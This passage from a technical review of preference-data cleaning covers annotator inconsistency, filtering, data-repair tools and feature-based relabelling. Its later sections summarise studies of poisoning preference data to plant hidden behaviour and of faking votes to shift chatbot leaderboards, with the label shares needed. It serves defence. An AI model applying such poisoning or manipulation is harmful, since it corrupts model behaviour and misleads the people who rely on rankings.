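| Genuine preference, not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection: 63, 85 | 1 | Train on it, using methods that allow for different values |

The sample is small, so the figures of 57% non-attitudes and 32% constructed preferences are only a rough guide. The sorting also relied on judgement. The researchers called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the ratings, and they acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical. They classed all 18 contradictions about greetings and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes, partly because content type was one of their criteria. Since they examined only contradictions, the sample can't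 show how many consistent answers are also non-attitudes.

Inattention is a simpler explanation. Someone moving a slider carelessly could rate a greeting 10, 50 and 100, and people probably pay least attention to trivial exchanges. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items, and that they vary with wording and content. So inattention probably doesn't explain everything, but a person can pass a check and still skim a greeting. Whether the annotator was inattentive or had no opinion about greetings hardly matters for a single rating, since neither kind of answer is worth training on. It does matter for the annotator's other ratings, because only inattention would cast doubt on them.

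### Filtering can also remove a point of view

These findings support deleting some records, since flipping a label doesn't help when the annotator has no preference. Repairing a cycle can create an opinion that nobody held. Someone who answers three comparisons at random produces a cycle only a quarter of the time, and otherwise the answers form a ranking that passes every consistency rule.

Deletion is harder to justify for constructed preferences. A person who chooses A in three out of four settings has a weak preference for A, and a developer could reasonably train on it with a weight of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for the alternative. The case for keeping genuine preferences is even stronger, including when one person disagrees with everyone else. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a more elaborate noise model would blur these distinctions, because each type needs a different treatment, not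 just a different error rate.

Filtering can also change the overall verdict. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

The scale may explain part of this pattern, because an annotator who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, the filter disproportionately removed people who saw less harm. There is no outside answer to check the verdicts against, so we can't conclude that noise had been hiding the truth. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering produces better reward models.

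### Whose data get removed

There is little evidence on whether automated cleaning removes more data from some social groups than from others. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained almost none of the variation in annotators' inconsistency, though they can't rule out small effects. A filter based on self-contradiction would therefore probably not remove much more data from one demographic group than from another. This evidence is indirect because they didn't compare how many records each group would lose.

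Filters based on disagreement with other people are more worrying. When researchers applied the Dawid–Skene model to DICES, a chatbot safety dataset, it treated legitimate minority views as incompetence. To see how this can happen, suppose 80% of a large group of annotators share one taste, the other 20% share another, and the two tastes favour different responses on half of all pairs. Suppose also that everyone mistakenly picks the response they like less 10% of the time.

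| | Majority taste | Minority taste |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the majority label | 90% | 50% |
| Gives the same answer when asked again | 82% | 82% |

If reliability is judged by agreement with the majority, people in the minority look the same as people who click at random. Crowd-BT would give no influence to someone with an estimated reliability of 50%. Asking the same questions again would show that people in the minority are as careful as people in the majority, while random clickers would repeat their answers only half the time.

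The harm would fall on a particular social group only if tastes differ between groups. A developer could check this by comparing how many records cleaning removes from each group in a dataset that includes annotators' demographic details. Tests of cleaning methods usually report accuracy and win rates, which can improve even if one group's records disappear.

### One person and one criterion

Defenders of repair can accept much of this criticism by narrowing the rules. The earlier rule against three-way cycles already applies to one annotator u and one prompt p. Adding a criterion k, such as honesty, gives

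not [ Pref(u, p, k, a, b) and Pref(u, p, k, b, c) and Pref(u, p, k, c, a) ].

Condorcet's three annotators don't break this rule, because none of them individually has cyclic preferences. The cycles built from UltraFeedback don't break it either, because each one mixes criteria. Someone who ranks three responses in a cycle on honesty alone does break it.

Even critics of reward models accept something close to this rule. Liu and colleagues assume that each person has a strict ranking, since otherwise a model could not be aligned with even one individual. When people disagree, the developer must then decide whose preferences to serve, and can average them, train a separate model for each group or use a minimax mix, without calling anyone's answer an error.

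Even under the narrower rule, a contradiction can come from two reasonable readings. The annotator who gave the Kanye West answer 87 and then 54 may have seen it first as balanced and later as evasive. Naming the criterion more precisely would help, but an annotator who consistently reads "helpful" differently from everyone else would still satisfy the rule. When someone breaks the rule, the safest response is to ask again or record a tie, because the cycle doesn't show which label is wrong.

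The narrower rule also needs data that most developers don't have. Anthropic-HH records neither the annotator nor the criterion behind each choice, so nobody can check the rule there. New projects could store both at little cost. Repeating questions costs more, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only a small subset of items. Nobody yet knows how few would be enough.

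## Human correction of what the software infers

Asking people to judge records again is expensive because each answer settles only one label. A developer can instead have people check a rule, a feature of the responses or a group of similar records, so that one decision corrects many labels.

Suppose software picks out 1,000 records in which the longer response won although it contained a factual error. A reviewer reads 50 of them, chosen at random, and finds 40 wrong labels, which puts the group's error rate at about 80%, with a standard error of six percentage points. Flipping all 1,000 labels would correct about 800 and spoil about 200, so the reviewer's 50 judgements would reduce the number of wrong labels by about 600. If the reviewer had found only 15 wrong labels, flipping the group would have raised the number from about 300 to 700, because flipping helps only if more than half of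 a group's labels are wrong.

### Choosing which question to ask

Database researchers faced the same shortage of human time. *Guided Data Repair* (Yakout, Elmagarmid and colleagues, 2011) describes a program that proposes corrections to a table and presents them to a user for review, starting with those likely to help most. In the paper's example, a rule assigns zip code 46360 to Michigan City, Indiana, and four of a table's eight rows break it. The program proposes changing the city in three of these rows and shows the changes together so that the user can check them quickly.

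To decide which group of changes to show first, it estimates the benefit of asking about each one:

benefit = Σ over rules w × Σ over changes p × (violations removed) / (rows that would then satisfy the rule).

w is the share of the table's rows that the rule covers, and p is the probability that the user will accept the change. The three changes have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Each would remove one violation and leave one row satisfying the rule, so the benefit is 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6) = 1.05. A small group of likely corrections can therefore rank above a large group of doubtful ones.

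Within a group, ten decision trees predict whether the user will accept each change. The program first shows the user the least certain changes, where the trees' predictions differ most. It then retrains the trees on the user's answers, and they might learn, for example, that one data-entry clerk often gets the city wrong but the zip code right. Once the predictions look good enough, the user can let the program decide the remaining changes in the group.

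Yakout and colleagues tested this on two tables of about 20,000 rows. With about 1,000 answers, the program achieved 90% of the possible improvement on one table and 94% on the other. The answers came from correct copies of the tables, so the tests measured how well the program chose its questions but not how well people would answer them.

*Interactive and Deterministic Data Cleaning* (He, Veltri and colleagues, 2016) describes Falcon, a program that takes a correction the user has made and looks for a rule that would extend it to other rows. In a table of drug tests, for example, a user replaces the vague entry "statin" with a chemical formula in a row from the Austin laboratory. The right rule makes the same replacement in every Austin row, which fixes a second error. Replacing "statin" throughout the table would be wrong, because the Boston laboratory tests a different statin. A rule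 can require a match on any combination of four columns, so there are 16 possible rules. The user doesn't have to judge all of them, because if the user accepts a rule, every narrower version is also right, and if the user rejects it, every broader version is also wrong.

With at most two questions after each correction, Falcon needed 22% to 97% fewer user actions than correcting every error by hand. When He and colleagues simulated users who answered wrongly up to 5% of the time, Falcon still repaired the tables but needed more answers, because accepting a bad rule creates new errors that someone has to find.

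*UGuide* (Thirumuruganathan, Berti-Equille and colleagues, 2017) compared questions about rules, single values and whole rows, again with a simulated expert. Questions about rules caused no false alarms, but some errors went undetected when only a few questions were allowed. Questions about single values were easier to answer but caused more false alarms.

This advantage depends on rules that have no exceptions. A zip code can determine a state in every row, but "prefer the shorter answer" has exceptions, so a reviewer who approves that rule will also approve some wrong flips. Guided Data Repair has a more basic problem with preference data, because its benefit formula counts broken rules. Anthropic-HH contains almost no violations, so nearly every group would score zero, and a developer would need another way to find groups worth checking.

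### Finding the features that win votes

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, form the groups from the text of the responses. Their method, WIMHF, which they presented at ICLR 2026, has three steps:

1. **Find how the responses differ.** An embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and WIMHF subtracts one response's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that has to rebuild its input from a few active features, then learns 32 features that describe these differences. About four are active for each pair. A feature's sign shows which response has more of it.
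2. **Describe each feature.** GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model reads 300 other pairs and judges which response fits the description better. WIMHF keeps the description if these judgements correlate significantly with the feature's values.
3. **Estimate which features win votes.** A logistic regression fits P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ), where z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count. Including ℓ prevents a feature from getting credit merely because it goes with longer responses.

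The first two steps don't use the votes, so a developer can run them before paying for annotation to see what choices the responses would give people.

The next table shows some features that WIMHF found. The third column gives the change, in percentage points, in a response's predicted chance of winning when it has more of the feature than its rival. Community Alignment is a dataset in which one language model wrote four responses to each prompt, meant to express different values.

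| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual roleplay or descriptions | −14 | 9% |
| Anthropic-HH | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |

LMArena's voters and Anthropic-HH's annotators have opposite preferences about refusals. A developer who trains on both datasets mixes two policies, even if each dataset is internally consistent.

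The features explain some datasets much better than others. Given one comparison that response A won and one that response B won, predictions based on the features correctly identified which was which 70% of the time on LMArena, close to the 72% for a reward model trained on the full text. On Anthropic-HH, the features reached only 59%, compared with 79% for the reward model, so a reviewer who relied on them there would miss most of what decides the votes.

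### Reversing the votes against refusals

In the LMArena pairs with the strongest refusal feature, Movva and colleagues found that one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often supplied unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the second. The researchers flipped the preference labels on the 1,000 strongest examples and trained a small reward model on the result.

A single decision about one feature raised the model's accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Its accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly. The experiment compared flipping the votes only with leaving them alone, so deleting them might have achieved part of the gain.

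Flipping the votes that Movva and colleagues call misaligned replaced the voters' judgement with the developer's, rather than fixing slips. The voters were consistent, so the methods in earlier sections would have found little to correct. The votes contained no cycle, Dawid–Skene would have rated people who voted with this majority as reliable, and a reward model trained on the votes would have predicted the same preferences.

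A developer has good reasons to do this, since it is responsible for what its chatbot does, and visitors who vote for a toxic answer haven't been asked to set its safety policy. But the same procedure could reverse votes about religion or politics just as easily, and the dataset would still look like a record of human preferences. Even the effects of the sustainability feature differed with annotators' country and political leaning, so a single decision about it would favour some groups over others.

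The developer may reasonably decide what to train on, but it should record such flips as policy decisions rather than corrected errors. It should keep the original vote beside the new label, along with the feature that prompted the change and the name of whoever approved it. Outsiders could then dispute the policy, and the developer could reverse it.

The case for flipping votes is weaker when they are used to rank chatbots, because the ranking is supposed to show what visitors prefer. When Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's ratings with the 1,000 flipped votes, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A safety-adjusted ranking no longer measures only visitors' preferences, but it is useful if the site publishes it next to the original.

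People can also make decisions about features without overwriting anyone's vote. Most annotators in Community Alignment preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Movva and colleagues let the weight on this feature vary by person and kept the other weights the same for everyone, which slightly improved predictions of individual choices. A developer could let users differ on formatting while applying one safety policy to everyone.

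### Principles in plain language

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for written principles that explain a dataset's labels. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which a language model judges responses by a written list of principles. Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) works backwards from the judgements to the list:

1. A language model reads each comparison and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
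2. The program groups similar principles together.
3. It picks one at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the whole dataset, and the program counts how often the result matches the original label.
5. The program keeps the principles with the most matches minus mismatches.

A person can then read the list and look for principles that nobody would defend. Findeis and colleagues did this with 400 candidate principles drawn from 1,000 comparisons, then tested the suspicious ones on about 13,000 comparisons. The principle "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57% of the votes in both Chatbot Arena and PRISM.

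Flipping all the votes that match this principle would be a mistake, because it would produce a dataset in which the wordier response never wins. The principle would match about half of all votes even if voters ignored length, so most of the matching votes were probably cast for other reasons. The principle shows that the dataset as a whole is biased, but not which votes the bias changed. A better remedy is to adjust for length during training, much as WIMHF's regression does.

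Movva and colleagues compared each method's top ten features or principles on every one of five datasets. After they adjusted for length, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features significantly predicted the votes, compared with 28 of ICAI's 50 principles. ICAI missed the LMArena voters' preference for unsafe answers and tended to find broader principles, such as answering the question directly and with specifics. But it did as well as WIMHF on PKU-SafeRLHF, and some of its principles added information to WIMHF's features, so a developer could use both.

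A developer could also edit the principles and have a language model relabel the data with them, but ICAI's limited accuracy makes this risky. In one test, Findeis and colleagues reversed all the labels in a human-annotated dataset and derived principles from 65 of the reversed comparisons. With these principles, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed labels on new comparisons, up from 27% without them. The test was deliberately hard, but relabelling at that accuracy would change about a third of the labels by mistake.

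Both methods find correlations, not reasons. Findeis and colleagues note that several lists may explain the same data equally well, and that someone could pick the one that supports a prejudice about a group of annotators.

A developer who collects new data can ask annotators for their reasons. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people which features mattered when they chose between two mushrooms or two flights. If someone says only colour and shape mattered, the program assumes weight didn't. It then swaps the two mushrooms' weights and records the same preference as an extra comparison. With four unmentioned features, one answer could produce 15 extra comparisons. In a user study, the added questions did not significantly increase the effort of labelling. The method is harder to apply to chatbots, because a program can't swap the tone of two responses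 as cleanly as it can swap two weights.

### When a description misleads the reviewer

The sustainability feature in Community Alignment shows how a reviewer could go wrong. Its description suggests annotators were hostile to environmental concerns, but 75% of them identified as politically centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A reviewer who saw only the description might flip these votes to remove an apparent bias, and so train a chatbot to bring up sustainability when nobody had asked about it.

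WIMHF is prone to this kind of error because it computes its features from the responses without the prompt. Adding the prompt improved predictions only slightly on average, but the prompt could still change the meaning of a vote in some cases.

Descriptions can also be vague or partly wrong. The average correlation between the feature values and the second model's judgements was 0.33. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a description can pass the significance test with a correlation of about 0.18, which would account for only about 3% of the variation in the feature.

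Two other checks are more encouraging. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, while 33% matched randomly chosen inactive features. Three outside researchers rated 47 of the descriptions. By their median ratings, all 47 were clear and 41 were helpful. The researchers judged whether they understood each description, but not whether it was accurate.

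Movva and colleagues advise users to treat a description as a starting point and read pairs with a range of feature values. This matters most near the cutoff for flipping. The strongest examples of refusal involved toxic requests, but weaker ones may include refusals of harmless requests, where the voters were right to object.

### What human checking added to Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a much larger, two-stage project in which a limited number of human judgements guided the checking of 40 million preference pairs.

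The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. People checked some of the labels, and the developers tested a reward model against those. The program then searched the unchecked data for pairs similar to those on which the model was wrong or unsure. It fetched eight similar pairs for each wrong answer, three for a right answer given with 70% confidence, and one for a right answer given with 95% confidence. Like Guided Data Repair, this method concentrates effort where it is likely to help. AI judges labelled the new pairs, using similar human-checked examples as a guide.

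The second stage used no further human work. If the best reward model's preference matched a pair's existing label, the program generally kept the pair. If not, AI judges decided, again with human-checked examples as a guide. A second reward model, trained only on the human-checked labels, served as another check. In the end, 26 million pairs remained.

The developers then tried flipping the discarded pairs in which people or AI judges had preferred the response originally labelled as rejected. In an early version with 16 million pairs, adding the flipped pairs improved the reward model in every round. In the final version, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 88.6 on seven benchmarks with the flipped pairs and 85.8 without them. In Yeh and Li's benchmark of cleaning methods, however, removing suspect records worked better than flipping them. The results may differ because the flips in Skywork-Reward-V2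 were based on a fresh judgement of the two responses, whereas many cleaning methods flip a label only because a reward model disagrees with it.

To measure how much human work contributed, the developers repeated part of the first round in several ways. Filtering new pairs with AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Giving the AI judges similar human-checked examples added another 0.9 points. Human filtering gave the largest gain, 2.3 points over the starting model.

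A separate test varied the help that the human annotators received.

| What the annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new data (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also the full protocol, with search engines and other tools | 74.2 |

The annotators labelled a different set of pairs under each condition. Before the test, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain of 0.4 points could come from the choice of pairs. The 3.2-point gain with the full protocol is much harder to explain that way. The protocol required annotators to look up factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they had to make the final decision themselves. People therefore seem to have helped most when they could get information they weren't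 shown.

### Reviewers who follow the machine

The AI-written notes might also have influenced the annotators' opinions. Someone who reads that a good answer "should be concise" may start to prefer concise answers. The benchmark scores can't show whether this happened, because an annotator who adopts a sensible suggestion without thinking will also produce good labels. Guided Data Repair likewise shows its own prediction beside each proposed change, but it was tested with simulated users, who could not be swayed.

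This tendency to stay close to a suggestion is called anchoring, and it could undo much of the benefit of human review. Suppose a program suggests 1,000 flips, of which 600 are right, and a reviewer who thinks about each one judges it correctly 80% of the time. The reviewer accepts 480 good flips and 80 bad ones, for a net gain of 400 correct labels. If the reviewer instead accepts half of the suggestions without thinking and judges the rest as before, 540 good flips and 240 bad ones get through, and the net gain falls to 300. The approval rate still rises from 56% to 78%, so the program appears to have improved. If the program also learns from the approvals, it will assign higher confidence to its wrong suggestions.

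Developers can reduce the risk by asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the suggestion. They can also measure it by showing the suggestion to only half of the reviewers, or by including some suggestions they know are wrong. None of the papers on the repair systems described here reports such a test with real reviewers.

### Letting people revise their own choices

If an annotator's judgements contradict one another, the developer can show them to the annotator and ask which one to change. The correction then comes from the person whose preference the record is supposed to represent.

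Economists have tried this with choices between lotteries. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked people which axioms, or general rules of consistent choice like the rule against cycles, they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The participants then chose between lotteries, and if their choices broke an axiom they had endorsed, they could reconsider both the choices and the axiom. According to *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023), 47% of participants with such a conflict changed their choices to fit the axiom, 13% withdrew their support for the axiom, and 40% did neither.

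People who changed something therefore usually changed their choice and kept the rule, which supports treating many contradictions as mistakes. In a 2019 working paper, Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that most violations in their sample were mistakes, though by the 47% figure the share would be just under half. A developer who repaired every contradiction automatically would overrule many people who would not have changed their choices if given the chance.

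Some participants may have revised their choices because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that experiments of this kind all involve "some sort of 'education' or 'preaching'". But participants did not accept every rule they were offered. Nielsen and Rehbeck included control axioms for comparison, and 64.5% of participants endorsed none of them, while 60% endorsed all six standard axioms.

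The method could help with isolated cycles, where software has no basis for choosing which label to flip. In the earlier example, each label was 60% likely to be right. If the annotator judges one of the pairs afresh, with the same flip rate of 0.2, the new answer has an 80% chance of being right. This assumes that the annotator rereads the responses instead of repeating the earlier answer or picking whichever one removes the cycle. The developer should therefore not indicate which label looks wrong, and should let the annotator record a tie or keep all three answers.

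People may find it harder to reconsider their choices between chatbot responses than between lotteries, whose prizes and probabilities are fully stated. Someone who had no settled preference may form one during the review, and the revised answer would then be consistent but no more genuine.

The developer must also still be able to reach the annotators, which is impossible for Anthropic-HH. People can reconsider a contradiction only if they have produced one, so the LMArena visitors who voted against every refusal would have had nothing to revise.

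## Which wrong labels show up as contradictions

A rule against cycles can reveal a wrong label only if that label conflicts with other labels, and most wrong labels don't. The number of wrong labels a developer can find this way depends on how much the comparisons overlap and on why the labels are wrong.

### Three responses and eight outcomes

Suppose a prompt has three responses whose true order is A, B, C, and an annotator compares each pair once. Each label is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The table lists every possible outcome.

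| Wrong labels | Probability | At ε = 0.2 | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1 − ε)³ | 51.2% | A, B, C |
| A–B | ε(1 − ε)² | 12.8% | B, A, C |
| B–C | ε(1 − ε)² | 12.8% | A, C, B |
| A–C | ε(1 − ε)² | 12.8% | Cycle |
| A–B and B–C | ε²(1 − ε) | 3.2% | Cycle |
| A–B and A–C | ε²(1 − ε) | 3.2% | B, C, A |
| B–C and A–C | ε²(1 − ε) | 3.2% | C, A, B |
| All three | ε³ | 0.8% | C, B, A |

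Two of the outcomes are cycles, and their probabilities add up to

ε(1 − ε)² + ε²(1 − ε) = ε(1 − ε) [(1 − ε) + ε] = ε(1 − ε).

At ε = 0.2, 49% of triples contain at least one wrong label, but only 16% form a cycle. Cycles therefore reveal about a third of the faulty triples. The rest give a ranking that is consistent but wrong.

Finding a cycle is also easier than repairing it. Flipping one of the three labels at random, as in the earlier example of an isolated cycle, restores the true order only 27% of the time. A single label is wrong in 80% of cycles, and a random flip corrects that label in a third of those cases.

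Real annotators probably make detection harder, because they make more mistakes on close calls. A lone mistake between neighbours in the ranking swaps them without creating a cycle. Suppose the flip rate is 25% for A–B and B–C but only 10% for A–C, so the average is still 20%. Cycles then appear in 11% of all triples and in 23% of those with at least one wrong label. Half of these cycles contain two wrong labels, and flipping one label at random in a cycle restores the true order only 17% of the time.

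### More votes and more responses

The developer could instead collect all three votes on one pair. If at least one vote is wrong, the votes disagree 98% of the time, because they agree only when all three are wrong. Overall, the majority is right 90% of the time. But the developer learns nothing about the other two pairs.

With three votes on each of the three pairs, all three majority labels are right 72% of the time, up from 51% with single votes. If the majority labels form a cycle, the developer can flip the label with the narrowest majority, choosing at random between ties. This restores the true order in 53% of these cases, twice as often as with single votes.

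A wrong label is also more likely to show up as a contradiction when the prompt has more responses, because each label then belongs to more triples. The next table assumes one vote on every pair and a flip rate of 0.2.

| Responses | Comparisons | Chance of a wrong label | Chance of a cycle | Faulty groups exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 49% | 16% | 33% |
| 4 | 6 | 74% | 43% | 58% |
| 5 | 10 | 89% | 69% | 77% |
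| 8 | 28 | 99.8% | 98.7% | 99% |

A cycle shows that at least one label in the group is wrong, but the developer still has to find out which. In the simulations from *Voting with the Graph* described earlier, 88% of the deleted arrows were wrong at a flip rate of 0.1 and 79% at a flip rate of 0.3. A lone flip between two responses next to each other in the true ranking never creates a cycle, however many responses there are, so only another vote on the same pair can expose it.

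### How much the public datasets overlap

The main public datasets contain few of these overlaps. UltraFeedback has several responses per prompt, but developers often reduce them to a single pair by keeping the response with the highest overall score and a randomly chosen one of the others, as Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) did in *PoisonBench*.

| Dataset | Judgements of each pair | Annotator recorded | Possible contradictions |
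|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | One | No | Almost none |
| Arena votes | One | User ID in one release, session ID in another | Almost none |
| UltraFeedback | AI scores for each response | Not applicable | None within the overall scores |
| HelpSteer2 | Three to five | No | Between people |
| MultiPref | Four | Yes, with about 184 judgements each | Between people |

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* describes PKU-SafeRLHF as having the same basic format, with a prompt, two responses and a label, but doesn't count how often a prompt or an annotator recurs.

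### Links between prompts

If every prompt has one pair of responses and one vote, rules can find contradictions only by linking different prompts. For example, a developer might require two nearly identical questions to have the same answer. But small differences between questions can change which response is better, and the rule then flags correct labels as contradictory.

If the right answers differ in 10% of the linked pairs and annotators flip 20% of labels, the linked labels disagree 36% of the time, and 18% of those disagreements contain no wrong label. If the right answers differ in 30% of the linked pairs, that share rises to 45%. Ghafouri and colleagues ran into this problem with PRISM, where fewer than half of the apparent self-contradictions involved identical responses.

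Comparisons can also be linked by the model that wrote each response. If each model is a point in the comparison graph, Arena votes on different prompts can form cycles even when no vote is wrong. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that models' win rates vary widely with the language and subject of the prompt. For example, one model could beat a second on Hungarian questions, the second could beat a third on programming, and the third could beat the first on poetry.

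Links based on features such as length or tone have the same weakness, since a short answer may suit one question and fail another. They may also miss many wrong labels in Anthropic-HH. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* compared the meanings of paired responses and found many more similar pairs there than in UltraFeedback, which leaves fewer clear differences to match across prompts.

### Random slips

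Constraints are best at detecting independent mistakes. If one annotator clicks the wrong button on one pair and another misreads a different pair, their mistakes conflict with correct labels where their comparisons overlap. This is why *Voting with the Graph* treats the cycles it reports among AI judges mainly as random error.

Slips may also be the least harmful kind of error. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* flipped 30% of the labels at random in four datasets, and the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. Their predictions mostly moved towards 50% rather than reversing. The paper calls the datasets "extremely noise invariant", but percentages of peak accuracy make the losses look small. If a model's peak accuracy is 70%, random guessing would score 50%, which is 71% of that peak, so a model that keeps 79% has lost most of its advantage over guessing. The 79% figure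 came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic-HH, where constraints can find almost none of the slips.

### Shared bias

If every annotator prefers the longer response, their labels rank the responses by length. A ranking contains no cycles, so the labels satisfy every rule even when the longest response is the least accurate. The votes against refusals on LMArena were consistent in the same way.

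When a shared bias makes annotators wrong more often than right, collecting more votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Suppose each annotator has a 70% chance of choosing a long, inaccurate response over a short, accurate one. The majority is wrong 78% of the time with three annotators and 84% with five. Any contradictions come from the minority who chose the accurate response, so a repair that overrules the fewest votes would flip their correct labels.

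To find such errors, the developer needs evidence from people who don't share the bias. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, use a small set of trusted labels for this. An influence function estimates how the model's performance would change if one training record had slightly more weight:

influence(d) = −∇L_trusted · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d).

Here ∇ℓ(d) is the gradient of the loss on record d, which determines how that record changes the model's weights. ∇L_trusted is the corresponding gradient for the trusted labels, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. If the result is positive, giving the record more weight would make the model fit the trusted labels less well, so the record is suspect.

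The trusted set determines which bias the method can find. Min and colleagues looked for length bias using 2,629 records in which the better response was also concise, and for flattery using 171 records in which the better response was objective. They flipped 6.56% of the labels in 15,000 helpfulness records from Anthropic-HH to favour longer responses, or 4.17% to favour more flattering ones. The method found the flipped labels more accurately than GPT-4o and several outlier-detection methods.

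Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original Anthropic-HH labels. People reviewed 100 of the records it flagged and judged 47 of the labels wrong. Flagged records are therefore well worth reviewing but not safe to flip automatically, since flipping all 100 would have corrected 47 labels and spoiled 53. The developer also has to suspect a particular bias before building a trusted set that can reveal it.

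### How few false labels it takes

Someone who deliberately falsifies labels can avoid contradictions by always favouring the same kind of response. Several studies suggest that they may not need many labels to change a model.

Fu and colleagues tested 22 language models after falsifying 3% of Anthropic-HH to make the models mention a chosen company, politician or political topic in certain conversations. Averaged over four targets, the rate of mentions rose by less than one percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most vulnerable. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. In other conversations, most models behaved almost normally, so an ordinary evaluation could easily miss the change. The false records contained altered text as well as false preferences, so the experiment doesn't show what false labels alone would do.

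*SAFER* (2025) summarises other studies that used even smaller shares. In one, false records making up 0.5% of the preference data planted hidden behaviour in a model. In another, flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model. The average MultiPref annotator supplied 0.44% of the judgements. Such an annotator would have less influence than these percentages suggest, because three other people judged each of the same pairs, a protection missing from datasets with one vote per pair. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that someone who can only flip existing labels has less freedom than someone who can add new records.

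Public rankings can be just as sensitive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated false votes on Chatbot Arena, using records of about 1.7 million real votes. Moving one of the top five models up or down one place took between 163 and 3,125 false votes, or less than 0.2% of the total. Fleisig and colleagues found that many models in a dataset of about 100,000 votes could rise two or three places if fewer than 2% of the votes were false. The number of false votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the dataset's size, so manipulating a large site is harder but still possible.

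These were simulations, and Chatbot Arena's operators said at the time of the first study that they knew of no actual attempt. A ranking can also be fragile when every vote is honest, because a few votes determine the order of two models that are almost tied. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes can change a ranking.

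### Trusted labels and provenance

One defence is to look for records that differ from a set of trusted ones. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested this on preferences between generated images, using clean pairs to set each detector's threshold. Detectors based on a reward model caught at most 8.6% of the planted false pairs and flagged 5% of the clean ones. If 100 of 10,000 records were false, the best of these detectors would catch about nine of them and flag 495 good records, so fewer than 2% of the flagged records would be false. Other detectors did worse than random selection.

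Trusted labels are more useful for checking people, because evidence accumulates over many answers. Suppose honest annotators are wrong 20% of the time. Someone who falsifies 25% of their labels and makes honest mistakes on 20% of the rest is wrong 40% of the time. If the developer mixes 50 questions with trusted answers into each person's work and investigates anyone who gets at least 15 wrong, this catches 95% of such falsifiers and wrongly flags 6% of honest annotators.

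The check doesn't catch an annotator who rarely lies. Someone who falsifies one label in twenty would get about 12 of the 50 questions wrong, compared with 10 for an honest annotator. The check also fails if an annotator lies about only one subject and the trusted questions don't cover it. A developer should include more trusted questions about subjects where annotators would have a reason to lie, such as comparisons between commercial products.

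The developer can act on such a check only if each record includes its provenance, meaning who supplied the label, when, and through which project or contractor. If some of one person's labels prove false, the developer can then find that person's other labels and retrain without any of them. Fu and colleagues note that model owners usually lack a full history of preference data that others created. Users of Anthropic-HH, for example, cannot use a suspicious label to find others by the same person.

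### Limits on influence

A developer can also reduce the damage without knowing who is dishonest, most simply by limiting how many labels each person may contribute. If each account may contribute m labels, someone who needs N labels must control at least N/m accounts. Requiring a verified email address or phone number to log in makes each account harder to obtain, but it may also discourage honest people who want to stay anonymous.

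Limiting prompts per account hinders vote manipulation more than limiting votes. In the Chatbot Arena simulations, lifting the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 false votes but about 206,000 prompts, because the model appeared in few comparisons. An attacker would need 32 accounts under a limit of 100 votes per account, but 2,060 under a limit of 100 prompts. Fleisig and colleagues likewise recommend preventing visitors from viewing many comparisons without voting.

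The trimming method of Yang and colleagues, which removes the K records with the greatest potential effect, limits the influence of records instead of people. K is the largest number of false labels the developer expects. Each record's score depends on how much its two responses differ, so flipping the label doesn't change it, and the developer needs no trusted labels. For simple models with N records, Yang and colleagues prove that the average gradient then differs from its value on the full, clean dataset by at most

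(S + Kδ) / N + Kδ / (N − K),

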